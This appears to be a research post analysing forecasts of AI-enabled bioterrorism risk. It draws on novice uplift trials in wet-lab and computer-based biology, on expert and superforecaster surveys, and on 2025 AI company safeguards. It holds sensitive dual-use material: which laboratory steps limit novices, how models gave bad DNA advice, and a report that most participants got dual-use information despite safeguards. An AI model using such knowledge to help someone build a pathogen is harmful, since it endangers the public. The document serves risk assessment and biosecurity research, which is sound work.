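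The reviewers were as uncertain as Righetti. Righetti's baseline interval spans a factor of 70, and the reviewers' spans a factor of 100, from 0.01% to 1%. The reviewers' limits are medians of the limits each reviewer gave, so they show how unsure a typical reviewer was, not how much the reviewers disagreed. People this unsure can easily accept the same central estimate without much evidence for it.

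The risk intervals before and after AI crosses the thresholds overlap, but they could do so even if the risk were certain to rise, because much of the uncertainty, such as how often a release would spread, affects both estimates in the same proportion.

The size of the increase still depends on who the likely attackers are. Righetti puts R among biology PhDs at between 0.03 and 3 attempts per million people a year. With everything else in the table unchanged, crossing the two thresholds multiplies the risk by about 17 at the low end of that range but only 2.7 at the high end, where most of the danger already comes from people who need less help. Two forecasters who disagree about the multiplier may therefore disagree about how often biology PhDs would attempt an attack, and not about AI. A single conditional forecast would not show this.

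Small choices elsewhere also affect the result. Righetti's text puts operational success for novices at 50% after adjusting for their ability, but the tables use 26%. Using 50% would raise the baseline only from 0.16% to 0.20%, but would raise the risk in the AI scenario from 1.14% to nearly 2%. Because the model is explicit, a reader can find this discrepancy and work out its effect, which would be impossible if an expert had only answered "1.5%".

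Better data would help more for some parameters than for others. If Righetti's ranges for A, L, O and R are independent and lognormal, the 90% interval for the chance that a science graduate both attempts an attack and is able to carry it out spans a factor of about 580. A trial that measured L perfectly would reduce that factor to about 180, while knowing R perfectly instead would reduce it to about 80. Laboratory trials can therefore remove a good deal of the uncertainty, but the largest part comes from R, which concerns motives that such trials don't address.

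That remaining uncertainty is wide enough to affect policy. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, which counts as severe harm under OpenAI's safety policy. But the 90% interval for deaths in the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, or about $10 billion to $2.7 trillion at the same value per life.

Righetti thinks government agencies may be able to narrow the estimate of R with private information, because public records miss plots that people abandoned or the police stopped quietly. Public sources list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or about one every three years. But some specialists Righetti spoke to believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

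## Whether a test score stands for the ability forecasters had in mind

The experts who put the risk at 1.5% in the 2025 survey had to imagine what an AI that matched a top team of virologists would let people do in a laboratory. One may have pictured a beginner making a live virus with a chatbot's help, and another a trained biologist finishing a project a few weeks early. The forecast's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of these assumptions. If a model can reach the score and still help little in a laboratory, the 1.5% estimate describes a more dangerous situation than the one that arose when o3 reached that score.

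Active Site's trial tested the picture of the beginner. It began in June 2025, two months after o3 matched the virologists, and the novices could use o3 and other leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### What the novices managed

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report recruiting 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and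 getting cells to produce a virus that researchers use to carry genes.

The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the novices had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Only four of the 77 novices with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The result rules out a large benefit but, with so few successes, not a moderate one. By a standard method, it is compatible with anything from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven. That range narrowly excludes the ten-point gain that Righetti uses as a laboratory threshold, although that threshold concerns science graduates making influenza virus. A rise from 6.6% to 12%, which is roughly a doubling of the odds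 of success, would still fit the data. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting such a doubling.

The novices with LLMs did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but meets it among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (80% against 63%). Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps follow one another and a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead.

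Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32 times, with a similarly wide interval. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, its modest estimate is probably the best single guess at what effect mid-2025 models had on beginners.

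### The same models at a computer

A second study of novices appeared eight days later, with a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, including the VCT. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

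Both groups of novices used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the gap between the two studies. The tasks differed, though. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices only had to give a correct answer, and they could often get one by asking a model and copying its reply.

The study was also smaller than it appears from its headline figure. Ten people without a scientific background answered the multiple-choice and written questions, sometimes with LLMs and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each. The ten answered many questions, so the estimate of their accuracy is fairly precise, but a different ten people might have used the models better or worse.

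Novices with LLMs scored 28% on the VCT, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, whereas o3 alone had scored 43.8%. The comparison is rough because the novices used several models, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone outperformed novices using them on many of the other tasks. The VCT condition in the 2025 survey was about a model working alone. A forecaster who inferred from that score what a person could do would have overlooked the drop in performance when a novice uses the model, which appears even before any laboratory work.

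*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the two studies and concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It also describes a case that neither study tested, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and pays trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out. The novice's poor laboratory skills would matter little in that case, and the fourfold gain might be the more relevant figure. A forecaster who had this case in mind could accept the laboratory result and still see no reason to lower the 1.5%.

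### Bad advice or unpractised hands

The reason the novices in the laboratory failed matters for forecasts. If they lacked hands-on skill, further gains by models on written tests would add little risk, but if the models gave them bad advice, the next generation might help them much more.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, examines the novices' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. The novices first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which takes a computer but no manual skill. Many of the 56 novices with LLMs who requested the right pieces also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted all 56 as having requested the right pieces, so when only 12 of them finished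 the task, the problem appeared to be manual skill.

By the new count, only 29 novices made their last attempt with the right pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% under the old count. The higher figure may overstate the novices' manual skill, because people who chose their DNA correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the other novices might have failed anyway for some other reason.

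They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. SecureBio makes the VCT and has a stake in whether benchmark scores predict practical ability, but other researchers could check these findings fairly easily by putting the novices' questions to newer models.

The DNA errors also show how a model can score well on a test and still give poor help. SecureBio left general molecular biology out of the VCT, so o3's VCT score could not have shown that models were bad at choosing DNA for a beginner. Someone making a virus has to succeed at every necessary step, including steps that no test covers.

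Hong and colleagues suggest another reason. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know which details to mention or what to ask next. About two-thirds of the VCT's questions come with an image, yet 40% of the novices with LLMs never uploaded an image. A novice may also fail to recognise a wrong reply. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

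More practice with chatbots might not have fixed this, since people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile, both of which are hard to explain in text.

Laboratory work may not always keep beginners out. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their warning some support. More than half of the novices without LLMs learned to grow human cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor. But only one in 15 of that group completed all three core tasks.

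### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. The table gives their median answers and the ratio of those medians.

| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
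| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Nearly everyone overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI. The trial's designers, who had consulted experts and run pilots, were also too optimistic, planning for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists did worst despite knowing far more about the work. Perhaps people who have grown cells for years forget how hard it was to learn. Parry and colleagues warn against giving the order much weight, since the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order more than three-quarters of the time.

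The order also depends on how accuracy is measured. The virologists expected more than four times as many successes without LLMs as there were, but their medians imply that LLMs would multiply success by only 1.3, almost exactly the pooled estimate for the core tasks. The superforecasters predicted novices' performance much more accurately, but implied that LLMs would double success. The pooled interval, 0.69 to 2.35, includes both ratios and the 2.3 implied by the whole sample. The trial showed that forecasters had misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner, but it gives much weaker evidence that they had misjudged how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances.

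Both mistakes matter for a risk forecast. Suppose a million people have the motive and the money to try making a virus. If 12% could succeed without AI and 27% with it, AI adds 150,000 people who could succeed. If 6.6% could succeed without AI and AI multiplies that share by 1.32, it adds about 21,000. Most of the difference comes from the larger boost that forecasters expected from AI, but the lower starting point matters too, because multiplying 12% by 1.32 would have added about 38,000.

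### From laboratory success to an epidemic

Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial result.

The trial result was a large surprise, but forecasters lowered their forecasts of an outbreak only slightly. Most thought that success in the trial was strongly linked to the ability to make an influenza virus, and they lowered their forecasts of that ability much more. They seem to have accepted that the trial measured a relevant skill but doubted that beginners account for most of the danger, which would explain the difference.

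Parry and colleagues also identified the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, judged on 12 questions about its results. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it, lower than the whole sample's in both rounds. This is slight evidence that people who understand the laboratory work better give lower risk estimates. Even within this group, however, the middle half of estimates before the result ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so people who predicted novices' performance well still disagreed on the much broader question of how often anyone starts an epidemic.

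The higher forecasts were for a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models and the same design and sample size. They were 0.7% if 25% of the LLM group succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did.

The forecasters did not expect either of these results soon. After learning the result of the 2025 trial, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of the LLM group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2030 ranged only from 8% to 15%. The forecasts of 0.7% and 1.3% therefore concern results that most of the group considered remote, as most experts in 2025 had considered a match with the virologists. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have so far risen faster than most forecasters expected. Laboratory success may not follow the same pattern, but the forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues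 reported that newer models had stopped making several of the old mistakes.

### A trial result as the condition

There is a good case for asking forecasters to assume a trial result instead of a test score. A forecaster told that AI has matched the virologists on a test still has to guess whether the score reflects useful advice, whether a beginner can get that advice from the model, and whether the beginner can follow it. A trial like Active Site's measures the combined effect of all three, though the forecaster still has to judge who would want to cause an epidemic and how a release would spread.

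In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Righetti, who co-wrote the trial paper, gives two reasons for calling the result informative. The result surprised most experts and superforecasters, and it gave a first measurement of how well novices do without AI, which specialists had long disputed. If a later trial finds a gain of, say, 15 percentage points, people will know what to compare it with. Righetti also found it very useful to have predictions on record before the result.

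A trial result is a noisier condition for a forecast than a test score. Suppose that newer models enabled 12% of novices to finish the core tasks. In a group of 77, chance alone could produce anything from four to 15 successes, or 5% to 19%. On the scale that Parry and colleagues' forecasters used, those results correspond to risks of 0.3% and nearly 0.6%. Researchers can measure a model's VCT score much more precisely, but the score is a less direct measure of the ability that matters. A larger trial would reduce the noise, and so would a condition based on how far novices get, since many more people complete the early steps than the whole sequence.

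The trial may also have understated or overstated what people could do outside it, and Righetti thinks nobody yet knows which. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks, learn to use the models well, or build tools around them. But Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and let the novices do the tasks separately rather than as one project. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

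The trial's largest gap is that it included no trained biologists. In Righetti's model, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk before AI crosses any threshold. Hong and colleagues think experts may get more from the same models, because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. Of the forecasters from the start of this section, the one who pictured a beginner has good reason to lower the 1.5%, at least for mid-2025 models, but the one who pictured a trained biologist has learned very little from the trial. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, but expects these studies to be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

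Trials are also slow. Active Site's took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while Righetti and colleagues were running it. The novices had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Money is less of an obstacle, according to METR, which estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark.

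Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers can then apply to each new model in between. This would suit conditional forecasting well. Forecasters could predict the next trial's result from the latest scores, and separately estimate how that result would change the risk of an epidemic. The first prediction would resolve within months and show whether the benchmark was a good guide. Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies if a trial later shows that the model helps novices.

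Newer trials have not yet filled the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory. In November 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small trial by the AI developer Reflection, in which novices used either its model Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because both groups had a capable model, the trial could show only how much Beam adds to the AI that people can already get. It could not show how much AI helps novices beyond what they can do with the internet alone, which is the comparison Active Site made. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

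## Whether risk estimates rose once the scores were reached

A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matches a team of virologists, has said in advance how their estimate should change. When o3 matched the team in April 2025, that person's baseline should have risen to 1.5%, unless they had also learned something that cut the risk back to 0.3%. Checking whether people updated as stated therefore tests whether they meant their conditional forecasts.

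The survey by Parry and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They began work on it after Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. Before learning the results of the laboratory trial, their 77 respondents gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028. That equals the baseline in the 2025 survey, whose experts had answered before anyone published a VCT score. The median does not show the predicted rise to 1.5%. Neither study makes this comparison or was designed for it.

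The later survey had only 77 respondents, but its sampling error can't explain the gap by itself. A standard method puts the 95% interval for their median between the 30th-lowest and 48th-lowest answers. Three-quarters of the respondents gave 1% or less, so the whole interval lies below 1.5%. The 1.5% figure also has a margin of error, and the true gap may be smaller than fivefold.

The comparison also assumes that o3 met the condition. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that o3, which scored 43.8% on the whole test, matched the best of five teams. But Hindustan Times gives scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models of 2026 and describes those scores as on a par with teams of top virologists. The two claims may rest on different teams or different questions. If strong teams do score that high, AI may have met the condition only after the later survey's first round, in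 which case the forecasts gave no reason to expect a rise by then. The Institute's finding deserves more weight because its researchers compared o3 with the teams specifically to check the survey's condition.

### Different people and a wider outcome

The 2025 survey's medians came from experts alone, while superforecasters made up a large part of the later group. If the later group was already less worried before o3, with a median of 0.06%, its members could have updated exactly as the experts said they would and still ended at 0.3%. That starting median is quite possible, since a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less even after o3.

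If this is the explanation, the fivefold multiplier still holds, but the baseline is less reliable, because the choice of whom to invite would change the risk estimate as much as the arrival of a model that matches expert virologists. The superforecasters probably don't explain a lower baseline, since their answers in the 2025 survey were similar to the experts'.

Estimates from other panels differ by more than a factor of five. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the 272 people in the MIT FutureTech study as AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries. Alsumaria's Arabic-language article *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that they gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm would lead to a catastrophe by 2030. They put the chance above 20% if no efforts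 are made to reduce the risk.

The MIT study's 12%, spread evenly over the four and a half years from its publication in June 2026, is nearly 3% a year, or about nine times the 0.3% in the epidemic surveys. Some of that difference comes from the definitions. The MIT study covered all kinds of weapons and counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, though its death threshold was higher, at a million, and it left out harms unrelated to AI. Nobody can say how much of the rest comes from the choice of experts, but a fivefold difference between two panels for that reason alone would not be surprising.

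The later survey also broadened the outcome to include outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, even if fewer than 100,000 people died. This can't explain why the estimate failed to rise, because a broader definition could only raise a consistent person's estimate or leave it unchanged.

The wider definition probably made little difference. In its AIRO forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute treats $220 billion in damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. At that rate, $1 trillion is equivalent to about 450,000 deaths, so most outbreaks that did that much damage would probably have passed the death threshold anyway. If the wider definition did raise the estimate, it hid a small fall in the estimated risk of a deadly epidemic.

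### Whether the forecasters knew

Some respondents to the later survey may not have heard about o3's result. SecureBio published the score in April 2025, and the Institute announced in July that it met the survey's condition, which TIME covered. The 30 biosecurity experts in the later survey had probably seen one or the other, but a virologist or a geopolitical forecaster could easily have missed both. If most respondents were unaware of the result, their answers don't refute the 1.5% conditional forecast, since they might have raised their estimates on hearing the news.

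However, respondents didn't need to know the VCT score to believe that AI could help people in a laboratory. They put the risk in 2028 at 0.3% even though their median forecasts for Active Site's trial implied that existing AI would more than double a beginner's chances of succeeding at hands-on work, which is a stronger claim than any written test score could support.

The survey by Parry and colleagues also contains a smaller version of the puzzle. When respondents were asked to assume a 25% success rate in a 2026 trial, their median estimate rose to 0.7%, even though the median forecaster had already expected a slightly higher rate, 27%, from the 2025 models. A success rate of about this size seems to have raised the estimate more when respondents were told to assume it than when they already believed it.

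Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.7% risk if 25% succeed and a 0.3% risk if only 5% do, and thinks the two results are equally likely. Their baseline should be 0.5%, not 0.3%. This mismatch is modest, and the medians may come from different people and different rounds of the survey. The imagined trial also had a fivefold gain in success, while the median forecasts for the real trial implied only a 2.3-fold gain.

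Even so, both comparisons point in the same direction. If people raise their estimates more when they imagine a result than when it happens, their conditional forecasts will overstate the risk estimates they give afterward. This would be a flaw in the method with any benchmark.

Another possibility is that some respondents took the Institute's 0.3% baseline, published before the later survey began, as the accepted figure and did not notice that the 1.5% now applied. The wide spread of answers suggests that most respondents did not copy a number, but a few who did could have pulled the median towards 0.3%.

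### The safeguards of 2025

AI companies took precautions between the two surveys. By April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks. In May, Anthropic applied stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's own trial, people using that model had done 2.53 times as well at tasks involved in acquiring a biological weapon. Google also strengthened its safeguards that year. According to Hindustan Times, the three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop such weapons.

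These decisions could explain why the estimates did not rise, in a way that favours the 2025 survey. Its experts had predicted that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in one of the influenza scenarios, but they did not answer the same question for the VCT scenario. If safeguards removed the same share of the added risk there, the risk would fall from 1.5% to about 0.43%. Someone who believed that AI had become more dangerous and that the companies had responded well could then estimate a risk near 0.3%.

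But the companies had done much less than the scenario assumed. The 2025 measures were voluntary and covered only the models of companies that adopted them. OpenAI itself released an open-weight model that August, and DNA synthesis companies still had no legal duty to screen orders.

New US rules for ordering synthetic DNA came too late for the respondents to know about them. Homeland Security News Wire's November 2026 reading list, *Our Picks*, includes a *Science* report on the rules.

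If the 2025 measures had half the effect of the full package, the risk in the VCT scenario would still be just under 1%. Their actual effect may have been less than half. In the computer-based study of novices, which used 2025 models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

The respondents were forecasting 2028 and may have expected stronger rules by then. But in mid-2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave only a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Rules for DNA orders are easier to pass than a ban on a product, but they may also be hard to pass by 2028. The experts who gave the 1.5% were also forecasting 2028 and presumably allowed for the safeguards they thought likely. New safeguards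 can therefore explain a lower estimate only if they went beyond what those experts already expected.

The precautions probably account for part of the missing rise. It is hard to see how they could account for nearly all of it.

### A score as a sign of fast progress

Most experts in the 2025 survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Supposing a match in early 2026 therefore meant imagining AI more than four years ahead of their expectations. An expert might then have worried about the dangers of everything else such an AI could do, as well as virology.

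On LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert's estimate of the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 was more than twelve times as high if overall AI progress was rapid as if it was slow.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. None of these figures is specific to biology, so they show only that experts' risk estimates depend strongly on the pace of AI progress in general.

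This at first seems to make the missing rise harder to explain. o3 matched the team even earlier than the scenario supposed, so if an early match was a sign of fast progress, its result should have been more alarming. The explanation works only if forecasters changed their minds about the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro had outscored the median individual virologist more than a year before o3's result, and a forecaster who learned this might have decided that the VCT had been within AI's reach all along and was a poor measure of how fast AI was progressing.

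A forecaster who reasoned this way would have been consistent, because their 1.5% estimate was for a world of very rapid progress and they later concluded that they were not living in one. Their forecast would be right about the danger in such a world, but AI matching the virologists would not be a reliable sign of being in it. A government that had planned to tighten its rules at that point would have relied on a signal that forecasters no longer took seriously.

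LEAP's single survey can't show whether experts became more worried as AI improved. Its baseline of 0.3% by 2030 also isn't comparable to the identical figure for epidemics, because it covers several years and a far larger catastrophe.

### Discounting a test once AI has passed it

Forecasters may have stopped caring about the VCT once AI did well on it, possibly for good reason. A conditional forecast has to cover every kind of model that might match the team, from one that only answers written questions well to one that could guide a whole project. After April 2025, people could try the actual model, o3, and see its mistakes. An expert who had imagined a dependable model could reasonably decide that o3 was less dangerous than that.

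The first model to pass a test may also be less capable than its score suggests. Suppose ten models are about equally capable overall, but each does somewhat better or worse on virology questions than its general ability would suggest. The first to match the team will probably be one that does better on them, so its score will overstate its general ability. This reason for discounting the score weakens as other models pass the same mark. By 2026 several had done so, with scores well above o3's, so a forecaster waiting for confirmation would have had it.

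Some people have the less respectable habit of treating each test as important until AI passes it and then pointing to a harder one, which looks much the same in a single survey. A person who does this every time will never raise their baseline estimate, however capable AI becomes, so their conditional forecasts are useless for planning. To guard against this, researchers could ask anyone who dismisses a score to name the next result that would change their estimate, and hold them to it.

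The laboratory trial later gave people a good reason to discount the VCT score, at least for beginners. It can't explain the 0.3%, because respondents gave that figure before they saw the trial's result, while they still expected AI to help beginners a great deal. If they did discount the score, either they were right only by luck or they thought beginners were not the main danger.

### Asking the same people again

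The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published the repeat survey of the original experts that it mentioned to TIME in July 2025. With such a survey, researchers could compare each expert's new baseline with that expert's earlier conditional forecast, so the very large differences between experts would not affect the comparison.

To separate the explanations, the researchers would have to keep the original wording and vary what they told people. One group would answer the baseline question again. A second would first be told that AI had matched the team, and a third would also assume that safeguards in 2028 were no stronger than they had expected when they first answered. A fourth would assume rapid AI progress in general as well. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts for someone who originally gave 0.3% and 1.5%, if no other explanation applied.

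| Reason for the missing rise | Asked again | Told of the match | Safeguards also held fixed | Rapid progress also assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The later panel was less worried | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% or more |
| People had not heard | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% or more |
| New safeguards offset the danger | about 0.4% | about 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% or more |
| The score stood for fast progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
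| People discount a passed test | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Real answers would be messier, since one person may have several of these reasons. The groups would also be small. In the later survey, 65 of 77 people returned after three months. At the same rate, about 57 of the original 68 experts and superforecasters would return, or about 14 per group, and more would probably drop out after a longer gap. Many of those who returned might not change their answers. Even after the surprising trial result, nearly half of the people Parry and colleagues resurveyed did not change their estimates of outbreak risk. The researchers would need to ask for reasons, to tell a considered decision from a lack of interest in revising the number.

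The summer of 2025 would have been the best time to do this. The experts may since have learned about the trial, newer models and the American rules on DNA orders, all of which could have changed their estimates. Researchers can ask them to set this knowledge aside, but nobody can be sure that they have.

AI forecasters would make the test easier to run. The models in the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO panel have estimated how much the risk of an AI catastrophe would rise if the top capability score in March 2027 reached the 75th percentile of their expectations. If the actual score is close to that level, researchers could run the same models again and see whether their baseline risk estimates have risen by about as much. They could also run each model with and without the news of the score, which they can't do with a person who has already heard it. AIRO replaces its models as higher-scoring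 ones appear, so the Institute would have to keep the September models running to make this comparison.

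## Whether accuracy on questions that resolve carries over to catastrophes

Asking the same experts again would show whether their forecasts are consistent, but not whether they are accurate. The usual way to judge accuracy is to compare predictions with what happened. For an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, that comparison would take too long.

### How little a quiet year proves

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, and a year passes without one. The first forecaster gave that result a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 98.5%. That result therefore favours the lower forecast by 99.7 ÷ 98.5, or 1.012 to 1. Someone who had given each forecast a 50% chance of being right would now give the lower one 50.3%.

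The likelihood ratios for successive years multiply, so it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower forecast by ten to one, and the true risk would have to stay the same throughout. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, cancelling out the evidence from about 133 years without one.

Forecasting tournaments score forecasts against outcomes. Under a quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.3%, a forecaster who states 1.5% loses an extra 0.000144 points a year on average, the square of the 0.012 gap. A forecaster who states a 60% chance of heads for a fair coin loses an extra 0.01 points a toss on average, about 70 times as much. A prize based on this score would therefore give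 forecasters almost no reason to work out whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

A logarithmic rule gives more weight to errors about small probabilities. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, the error about the epidemic raises the penalty about a third as much as the error about the coin. But epidemics are so rare that it would take a long time to find out who is right under any scoring rule.

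Conditional forecasts are even harder to score, because the condition has to come true first. If AI never enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, nobody will find out whether the experts were right to put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%. A forecaster who thinks a condition is unlikely can also answer carelessly without much fear of a bad score. AI has apparently met the virology condition, so the 1.5% forecast can be scored at the end of 2028, but a 2028 without a catastrophe would provide only the 1.012-to-1 evidence above.

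### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters may still earn trust by doing well on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute explored this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the months-long debate that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, answered questions about catastrophes as far ahead as 2100 and questions that would resolve within a few years. One aim was to learn whether people who did well on the short-term questions held different views about the catastrophes.

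Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports these median forecasts for biology. A catastrophe here means a pathogen kills at least 10% of all people within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Human extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
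| Human extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen differ a hundredfold, but the experts' figures come from only seven people. The tournament began with 14 biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and half of the 14 did not complete the final survey. The organisers also kept these questions out of the debates because they feared that participants would give one another dangerous ideas.

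The groups' forecasts of attacks before 2050 don't fit this pattern. The median expert expected no biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by non-state groups. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster, or that the experts feared routes the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The experts may also have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

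The superforecasters' two medians add up to almost 0.7% a year when spread over 28 years, more than twice the 0.3% baseline in the 2025 survey, which also counted accidents. The comparison is rough, because it adds medians and the participants were not all the same people, but it shows how much forecasts can depend on the way a question divides up the risk.

Smaller attacks would provide evidence sooner. The superforecasters expected two biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the experts expected 3.4. If such attacks are independent and none occurred by 2050, that would favour the superforecasters' estimate by about four to one. The same 28 years without a large epidemic would favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.4 to 1.

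### Accuracy and alarm in the early results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

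| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results make the late dates in the 2025 survey seem less peculiar to virology. If forecasters regularly expect AI to meet a condition later than it does, they will also underestimate the resulting danger in their baseline forecasts. Their conditional forecasts could still be right, because those assume the condition has been met.

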